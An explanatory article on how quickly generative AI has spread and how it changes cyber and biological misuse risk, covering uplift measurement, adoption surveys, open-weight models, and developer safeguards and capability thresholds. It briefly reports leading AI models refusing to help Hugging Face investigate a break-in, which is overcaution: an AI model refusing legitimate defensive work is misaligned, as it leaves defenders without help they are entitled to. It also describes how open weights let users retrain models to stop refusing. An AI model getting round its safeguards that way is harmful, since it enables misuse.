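# The spread of generative AI and its consequences for cybersecurity and biosecurity

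## Generative AI, dual use and the meaning of uplift

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content in response to a request. It reached mass use within about two years of OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People use it to draft letters, write programs and work through scientific papers. Criminals and state-backed hackers also use it in attacks on computer systems, and governments worry that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the disagreement about these risks is over how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, which is harder to determine than what the model can do.

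### One model, many tasks

Earlier AI systems each did one job. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand after questioning specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, had several hundred rules about bacterial infections. It could only suggest antibiotics, and adapting it to another branch of medicine meant interviewing more specialists and writing new rules.

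Deep learning replaced most of this handwork in the 2010s. A deep-learning system is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In those years, people typically supplied the right answers by labelling every example. A network trained on labelled photographs of animals could identify the species in a new photograph, but it could not translate a sentence, and each new task needed a new labelled dataset.

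Most of the data used to train a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, doesn't need labels. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text and code and train the network to predict each fragment from the ones before it, so the right answer is already in the text. The network needs some grasp of chemistry, programming and law to predict chemistry textbooks, program code and court judgments equally well. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, developers train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Everyone can then use the same weights, whether to get a recipe or to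 repair a program, without training anything themselves.

An AI model can be misused for hacking even if nobody set out to build a hacking tool, because skill at attacking software comes along with skill at writing it. Skill at attacking is usually strongest in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Hosted models, open weights and agents

Many frontier models are hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can safeguard the model with trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, account checks, and monitoring. It can also ban a user or withdraw the model.

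An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own hardware. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back once they are public, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. After release, the developer no longer sees what people do with the model, and a user with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Open weights also have benefits, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) discuss alongside the risks in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A hospital can use the model without sending patient records off-site, and outside researchers can examine the model directly. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account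 for most of the misuse risk at the frontier.

An AI agent is a hosted or open-weight model that can use tools such as a web browser, run code, and carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which gives a person instructions, an agent can do much of the work itself if the work happens on a computer.

### Why cybersecurity and biosecurity

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or an attacker exploit them. Advice that helps a student fix a failed experiment on a harmless microbe may also apply to work on a dangerous microbe.

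Nearly everything a general-purpose model does is dual use in a loose sense, but cybersecurity and biosecurity get most of the attention, partly because scarce expertise has held attackers back in both. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take specialists months, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the time and expertise required have kept advanced attacks in the hands of skilled and well-funded groups. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed to produce a biological weapon even with a trained virologist leading the work. Much of the expertise that attackers lack exists as text or code, which language models learn from. Nuclear weapons are different because they require enriched uranium or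 plutonium, which advice cannot supply.

The other reason is that harm in both fields can spread widely. Some pathogens pass from person to person, which is why Sandbrink thinks biological risks may exceed chemical ones. Similarly, a flaw in popular software is present on every machine that runs the software.

US policy has addressed cyber and biological risks together since at least October 2023, when an executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model". The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, has reproduced the definition, which covers models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by enabling powerful offensive cyber operations. A later order revoked that one on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part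 of the US Code. The Commerce Department still has its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. It also reported that scientists broadly expected that, within months, hacking ability on the level of Anthropic's Mythos model would spread, in some cases through open models, and cause disruption.

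### Uplift and its baseline

A correct answer from a chatbot adds little to the danger if the same person would have found it with a search engine. Uplift is the measure of what the AI adds:

uplift = P(success with AI and other tools) − P(success with the other tools alone)

Here P is the probability that a given kind of person completes a given task. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of novices complete a task using the web and textbooks, and 26 percent complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is then 6 percentage points.

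The other tools include the internet because a real attacker would have access to it. Measuring uplift against no tools at all would credit the model with information the attacker could already find in libraries and discussion forums. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which chatbots helped students without scientific training collect worrying information about pandemic pathogens, but no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. The exercise therefore showed that the chatbots could supply the information, but not how much uplift they provided.

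Choosing the baseline gets harder once many people already use AI. Kapoor and colleagues prefer to speak of marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. That comparison is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release one more model, but repeating it at every release can hide a large change. If each of ten successive models adds one percentage point to the chance of success, no single release looks alarming, but the total increase is ten points. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario. Measuring how far AI as a whole has changed the danger requires a baseline fixed at the tools people had before AI.

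Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, so that 1 means no gain. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both gains of four points, but the ratios are 5 and 1.08. If nobody succeeds without AI and a few people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, however rare success is. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. The warning is useful, but an infinite ratio doesn't show how large the gain is, and the difference is the better guide to how much harm to expect.

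Published claims about uplift need careful reading because organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the broad usage at the research organisation RAND, where uplift is any gain in human performance from access to AI, with that of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, where uplift studies concern harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model, with no human participants. Success can also be defined in several ways. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording the mistakes people make at each stage of a procedure as well as whether they finish, because a pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what a trial could show.

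### A model's score and a person's gain

Most tests of AI involve no users. The model answers questions or attempts puzzles and receives a score. A model can score high and still give its users little uplift. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a set of troubleshooting questions correctly. Novices with web access answer 60 percent correctly, and novices who also have the model answer only 70 percent, because some ask it the wrong question and others distrust a right answer. The uplift is 10 percentage points, which a reader could not work out from the model's score alone.

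A model's score can also understate how much it would help a person. A model working alone may fail at a small obstacle that a person would clear in a minute, so the two together may succeed where the model alone scores zero. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every study to have three groups: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Comparing the last two groups shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on the model's output.

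With AI agents, test scores become a closer measure of uplift, though more so in cybersecurity than in biology. If an agent can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, its own success rate is close to what an unskilled user would achieve with it. In biology, someone still has to handle the material in a laboratory, which written questions don't test. Trials with human participants can underestimate uplift if people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot.

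### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

Average uplift across all users does not show who gains. AI can help novices do what experts could already do (raising the floor) or help experts do what nobody could do before (raising the ceiling). Sandbrink applied this distinction to biology in 2023. He expected language models mainly to lower barriers for people with less training, and biological design tools mainly to extend what sophisticated groups can do. These tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules.

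The division of labour between the two kinds of tool has since blurred. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that agents can now operate biological design tools, which opens the tools to novices and lets experts try far more designs. The distinction between floor and ceiling is still useful because evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. For example, a trial with students can show whether the floor has moved, but not what a state laboratory might do with the same model.

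In cybersecurity, too, AI can raise both the floor and the ceiling. It raises the floor when an amateur runs an extortion scheme that once took a skilled gang, and the ceiling when a skilled team finds and exploits flaws faster than any team could without AI. Neither term captures the quantity of attacks well. Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", where more people can launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", where attacks become faster and more numerous.

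### From uplift to expected harm

Quantity matters because society suffers the total harm from all attempts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference for each type of attack, and add up the differences. The table shows the calculation for one type of computer fraud, using only invented numbers.

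| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2.0% | $500,000 | $10.0 million |
| AI raises only the chance of success | 1,000 | 2.1% | $500,000 | $10.5 million |
| AI raises only the number of attempts | 3,000 | 2.0% | $500,000 | $30.0 million |
| AI raises both | 3,000 | 2.1% | $500,000 | $31.5 million |

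The uplift is 0.1 percentage points, which a trial would probably fail to detect. On its own it adds $500,000, while tripling the number of attempts adds $20 million.

Suppose instead that the newcomers are much less capable than the existing attackers. The original 1,000 attempts succeed 2.1 percent of the time and the 2,000 new ones only 0.5 percent, which gives 21 successes plus 10, and $15.5 million of harm. The harm has grown by more than half, even though the average chance of success has fallen by about half, to roughly 1 percent.

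Attempts can multiply because each one takes less time and money, or because more people think the task is worth trying. Sandbrink notes that if AI merely makes difficult laboratory work seem more achievable, more groups may attempt it, and one of them may succeed. An uplift trial cannot detect such an increase, since the organisers assign the task to every participant and so fix the number of attempts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase in risk. Their inputs were estimates by experts and by language models playing experts, and they advise against relying on the exact figures.

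Anterola and colleagues account for wider access by multiplying the harm with AI by a factor. This factor is 1 for a model that the public can reach through a programming interface, less than 1 for one restricted to approved users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which people can copy and strip of safeguards. Their values are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out defenders, who may use the same models to reduce an attack's chance of success.

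With biological weapons, the expected harm may be large even if attempts are rare and unlikely to succeed, because one success could do so much damage. In another invented example, one attempt is made each year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and it doubles if AI raises the chance to 2 in 10,000. No feasible trial could detect that increase, because with 200 people in each group, the expected number of successes would be 0.02 without AI and 0.04 with it. Researchers therefore test easier, harmless tasks and use the results to infer how AI would affect the real one. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, they judged the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

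## Why generative AI spread faster than earlier technologies

The number of people who could misuse a technology depends partly on how many have it. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Among those with jobs, 27 percent had used it for work in the previous week. They concluded that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had at a similar stage.

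### The comparison with the PC and the internet

In October 1984 the US Census Bureau began asking people whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. It added the questions to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate. Bick and colleagues adapted the wording to generative AI, asking "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then about use outside the job. More than 10,000 people answered online in August and November 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population in age, education, occupation and other respects. Because an online survey might attract people who like technology, they also compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included people without internet access. Pew had found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT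 by February 2024, close to the 29 percent in the researchers' survey later that year.

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, about 20 percent of Americans used the internet two years after its mass-market launch, and about 20 percent used a PC after three years, the earliest point with data. The PC figure comes from the census questions, so it is closely comparable with the figure for generative AI. The internet figure is less comparable because the Census Bureau did not ask about the internet until 2001. For the early years, Bick and colleagues relied on the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that estimates use from subscriber records and counts people of all ages.

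The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues date the PC from August 1981, when IBM released its PC, and the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. They date generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Other dates are defensible. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, had been on sale since 1977, which would make the PC seven years old in 1984 and its spread even slower. An earlier date for generative AI would narrow its lead. OpenAI opened GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, to developers in 2020, so 2024 could count as year four. Internet adoption rose from 20 percent in year two to 60 percent in year seven, or roughly 36 percent in year four if growth was steady. Generative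 AI would still lead, but by 9 percentage points instead of 25.

Most of generative AI's early lead over the PC came from use outside work. In the economists' first figures, which they later revised upwards, 34 percent of people used generative AI outside work after two years, while 5 percent had used a PC that way after three. Use at work was nearly equal, at 27 percent for generative AI and 25 percent for the PC. A year later, generative AI was ahead at work too. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release.

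### Adoption in 2026

The economists have repeated their survey every quarter. Their data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, shows use rising each time, to 62 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online monitor, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, also gives 62 percent for May 2026, but it draws on the same survey, so it isn't an independent measurement.

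Other surveys cover different groups of people and different kinds of AI use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half used chatbots. The sample included people aged 65 and over, only 23 percent of whom did. *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports a higher figure because it covers AI tools of any kind. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* shows that the share of employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year has more than doubled since 2023, when it was 21 percent (Fortune, 2026).

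Growth in Europe looks similar. The share of euro-area workers using AI doubled from 26 percent in 2024, according to a European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people described in The Brussels Times's *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44 percent of employed respondents used it at least weekly by November 2026. Use across the whole population is lower and very uneven. In 2025, 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 used AI, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 to 74, and national figures ranged from 18 percent in Romania to 56 percent in Norway, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*. The overall EU figure in the table is from Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

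| Survey | Date | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Americans aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 62% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | US adults who use chatbots | 49% |
| Verasight | December 2025 to January 2026 | US adults who used AI tools in the past month | 64% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
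| European Central Bank, in The Brussels Times | 2026 | Euro-area workers who use AI | 52% |
| Eurostat | 2025 | People in the EU who used generative AI in the past three months | 33% |

### Why it spread so quickly

Deming's explanation starts with the computers and internet access people already had, which he told the Harvard Gazette were "base layers" that made generative AI easy to adopt. A family that wanted a PC in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, and an internet user in 1995 needed a modem and a contract with a provider. By 2022 about 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, and ChatGPT needed only a web browser. The makers of expert systems had no such network for reaching the public, but the makers of deep-learning systems in the 2010s did, so a lack of internet access can't explain why so few people knowingly worked with AI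 in that decade.

Price mattered as well. ChatGPT was free at launch, and only 3 percent of non-users in Verasight's survey gave expense as a reason for staying away. The spread of the PC also suggests that price matters. In offices, where employers paid, the PC spread about as fast as generative AI did at first. At home, where families had to pay, it spread far more slowly. Among earlier AI technologies, hand-built expert systems were expensive, but many deep-learning services of the 2010s, such as online translation, were free. A low price also makes adoption weaker evidence of value. A household that spent heavily on a PC must have expected a lot from it, whereas anyone can open a free chatbot out of curiosity. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar adoption rates at work need not mean similar benefits.

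People can also tell generative AI what they want in their own words, and rephrase if the answer misses the point. Users of expert systems had to answer a fixed series of questions. The voice assistants of the 2010s understood speech but could carry out only a limited range of commands, and applying a neural network to a new problem took a programmer. Only about one in five US adults feel extremely or very confident using a chatbot, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Still, fewer than a third of non-users say a major reason they don't use chatbots is that they don't know how, while six in ten cite lack of interest.

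A single generative AI model can do many different tasks, unlike the systems of both earlier waves of AI, so people who learn to use it for one task can try it on another with almost no extra effort. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. Workers with more experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs include a task where AI is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks.

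Finally, companies built the models into software that people already had. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries above search results, and by late 2024 about 14 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI inside existing programs, as with Microsoft's Copilot. Deep learning had spread this way before, through spam filters and photo sorting that reached enormous numbers of people who never thought of themselves as using AI. Expert systems lacked all five advantages, while the deep-learning systems of the 2010s mainly lacked two, an open-ended plain-language interface and the ability to switch tasks. None of these surveys measures how much each cause contributed.

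### Spread across occupations and tasks

Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones generative AI helped with. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, four out of five occupations had more than 20 percent of workers using generative AI at work. The highest rates were in computing, where 79 percent of software developers and 85 percent of information security analysts, who defend computer systems, used it. Some of the lowest were among fast-food workers (11 percent) and animal caretakers (5 percent).

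Users also report some of the largest benefits in coding. In Gallup figures from the second quarter of 2026, quoted by Human Progress, 77 percent of US employees who use AI for help with code said it improved their productivity. Programmers also use AI for related tasks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a spreadsheet of official survey results, which it turned into a chart of AI use by firm size.

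Computer and information research scientists have the highest rate of generative AI adoption of any occupation, 87 percent. Among all workers who prepare research reports or gather technical information from documents, about 61 percent use generative AI to do so, as do 58 percent of those who look for trends in data.

In medicine, AI is used more for paperwork than for physical care. The share of US health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent in early October 2026, slightly above the average for all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts official data. Yet only about 10 percent of licensed practical and vocational nurses used generative AI at work, and no worker in the sample used it to collect specimens from patients or assist with medical procedures. Patients also use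 it, and US adults under 30 are the most likely to ask a chatbot for medical advice.

Records of chatbot conversations suggest that use is concentrated in fewer tasks than the survey found. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft sorted their users' chats by task, the ten most common tasks accounted for between 46 and 61 percent of use, compared with 22 percent in the survey. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the companies sorted the chats. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a contract is doing legal work, but the company's classifier usually has no information about the user's occupation and labels the chat as editing. The survey is probably more reliable on this point, though it depends on people remembering what they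 did.

### How much people use it

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Only one occupation in six has an adoption rate above 70 percent, and no task does. The headline figures also include anyone who reports using generative AI, even if they open a chatbot only once a month. In late 2024, about two-thirds of people who used generative AI for work spent less than an hour on it on the days they used it.

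*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post based on the same survey, tracks the changes since then. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, and the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. The share of hours grew by 54 percent and the share of workers by 39 percent, so hours per weekly user rose by only about a tenth. The post concludes that existing users are relying on the technology more heavily, but most of the growth came from new users. Bick and colleagues likewise found that average weekly hours among people who use it for work had stayed flat since November 2024.

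Small changes in a questionnaire can shift self-reported use. Until August 2025, Bick and colleagues asked people about their use of generative AI only if they first said they had heard of it. That month, they asked a random half of respondents about use straight away. In this half, 88 percent had heard of generative AI, compared with 80 percent in the other, perhaps because some people had guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. According to their online appendix, the economists then raised their 2024 estimates of use by 5 to 6 percentage points, which is why the first version of the study reported nearly 40 percent and the published version 45 percent.

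Survey results differ more on how often people use generative AI than on whether they use it at all. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that a quarter of users do so every day, which would be about 15 percent of working-age adults, whereas Pew found that about a quarter of all adults use chatbots daily. Of the three surveys of AI use at work that the lab follows, two show continued growth and one shows a decline.

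### Why firms appear to lag

Surveys of businesses give much lower figures. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that only 3.7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and that about 10 percent said so by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. Under the new wording the share was 17 to 20 percent from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 24.6 percent by early October 2026. In the EU, adoption among firms with at least ten employees rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat.

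Part of the gap between firm and worker adoption rates comes from counting every firm equally, whatever its size. If an economy had 99 firms with 5 employees each and one with 495, and only the large firm used AI, 1 percent of firms would use it, but half of all workers would have an employer that did. Allen notes that 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more employ over half the workforce. The largest firms are also the most likely to use AI. In Willison's chart, 40.7 percent of them used it in October 2026, compared with 21 to 23 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by Census Bureau researchers, puts adoption at 18 percent when firms are counted equally and 32 percent when they are weighted by employment.

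Several things could explain the rest of the gap. Employees can use a free chatbot without telling anyone, although Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much. Spending records also give a higher figure than the official survey. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index compiled by Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers Ramp's own customers, who may not be typical, and leaves out free tools.

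### Productivity and the pace of change

Adoption has so far had little visible effect on firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Workers are more positive. US workers estimate that generative AI saves 2.2 percent of all work hours, including those of non-users. AI users in the euro area report a median saving of three hours a week, nearly 8 percent of their working time. But saving time increases output only if people use that time for other useful work.

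European Central Bank economists think the gains may already be partly visible in productivity figures for the wider economy. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) also found that labour productivity in Europe was higher where more firms had adopted AI. The higher productivity may have come first, though, since Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to use AI.

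People who expect AI to spread slowly distinguish between giving staff a tool and changing how an organisation works. Before a company hands a process to a model, it may have to retrain people, protect confidential data and decide who answers for mistakes. According to Gallup, only 14 percent of employees at US organisations that have introduced AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. Gallup also found that only 26 percent of all employees say their employer has communicated a clear plan for AI. This second stage could be long, as it was for the PC, which took until its 22nd year to reach 70 percent of American adults.

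Shallow use may be an early stage rather than a limit. If people need to learn to use generative AI only once, as Bick and colleagues suggest, their use should deepen as they gain experience. Average hours of use have stayed flat, but new users probably start lightly, which could hide heavier use among experienced users. Adoption at the largest US firms also rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026. Executives' forecasts are mixed. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, but in later results from seven countries, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, firms in most of the countries expected their use of generative AI to fall.

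Misuse can spread quickly even if organisations change slowly. Someone planning an attack doesn't need a training budget, a legal review or a manager's approval to use a model, while a hospital that wants to use the same model to help defend its network may need all three.

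## How dangerous capability reaches more people

Most dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model come from useful ones. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what the programmer assumed, and think of an input that breaks the assumption. Programmers do the same when they debug. Turning the flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, is also ordinary software work, in which the model writes code, runs it, reads the error and tries again. Breaking into a whole network requires planning over many steps, which any good coding agent also needs to do. Useful and dangerous abilities overlap similarly in laboratory biology.

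AI models' abilities in hacking, software and laboratory troubleshooting have risen together. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models progressed from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to some tasks in 2025 that typically require ten years of experience. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent, and they now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. This pattern could result from a shared cause or from separate training in each field.

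### Whether developers train models to hack

Anthropic's *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations* (2025), written with Carnegie Mellon University, reports that language models with no extra training in cybersecurity carried out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. The models needed a toolkit that translated their plans into working commands, so the toolkit's builders supplied some of the expertise.

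Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that it was probably the first model to practise cyberattacks seriously through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether an attack worked. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's guess.

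Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, lists hacking as an "emergent" capability that "developed faster than we expected". Yet the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same pre-trained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits for real flaws in the Chrome browser, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Its general coding scores also rose, and nobody outside Z.ai can tell how much the hacking practice contributed.

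What a developer can do about the risk depends on where a model's hacking skill comes from. If most of it comes from deliberate practice, the developer could leave that practice out of training, though this would make the model less useful to defenders. If it comes from general ability, the developer would have to build a model that is worse at programming to avoid it, so limiting access is more realistic.

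### Who can be refused, watched or cut off

A developer's control over misuse depends on how people access the model's abilities. People can use a hosted model, with or without being vetted, or run an open-weight one. They can also use a model that another company built by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs.

| Route | Whom the original developer can refuse | What it can watch | Whom it can cut off |
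|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, open to the public | Anyone whose request or account fails a check | Every request | Any account, though its owner may open another |
| Hosted, vetted users only | Everyone it has not approved | Every request, with a known organisation behind it | Any approved user |
| Open weights | Nobody after release | Nothing on users' own hardware | Nobody |
| Distilled model | Customers it catches collecting outputs | The collecting, but not use of the new model | The collectors, but not users of the new model |

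Deciding which requests to refuse is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes how the company sorts them. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as "dual use" and developing exploits as "high risk dual use". It planned to block most high-risk dual uses, along with the uses it prohibits, in future models for the general public. Refusals also hinder defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, investigated a break-in, leading US models declined to help and the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

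Vetting lets a developer give a security team help that it would refuse a stranger. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, largely because of the model's skill at building exploits. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Rosen and Covino argue in a policy memo, *After Mythos*, that limited access helps defenders only if they also share information quickly enough to repair the flaws they find. Rosen and Covino also warn that most frontier developers remain vulnerable to capable state and criminal hackers. Anyone who stole a model's weights could use it without vetting or monitoring.

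A restricted release also achieves less once a rival sells a comparable model to everyone. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about what the same ability would do without safeguards, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had them.

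### Capability thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set thresholds of dangerous capability, with safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches them. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the standard for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had.

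ASL-3 required protection against misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons, and paid outsiders to report weaknesses. To prevent theft, it required more than one person to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. These measures were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated states.

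OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls a model's ability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The fixed year prevents the baseline from rising with every new model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards it judges sufficient before it releases a High model. It first applied such safeguards for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

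Neither policy binds other developers. Filters let some harmful answers through and block some legitimate work, but a company that hosts its model can at least fix a weakness after someone finds it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards on hosted models limit access to dangerous capabilities only until someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that takes. In mid-2026, the institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and counted the months between their releases and those of earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

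The main evidence came from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and cryptography. The easiest 18 suited someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest 8 typically required at least ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

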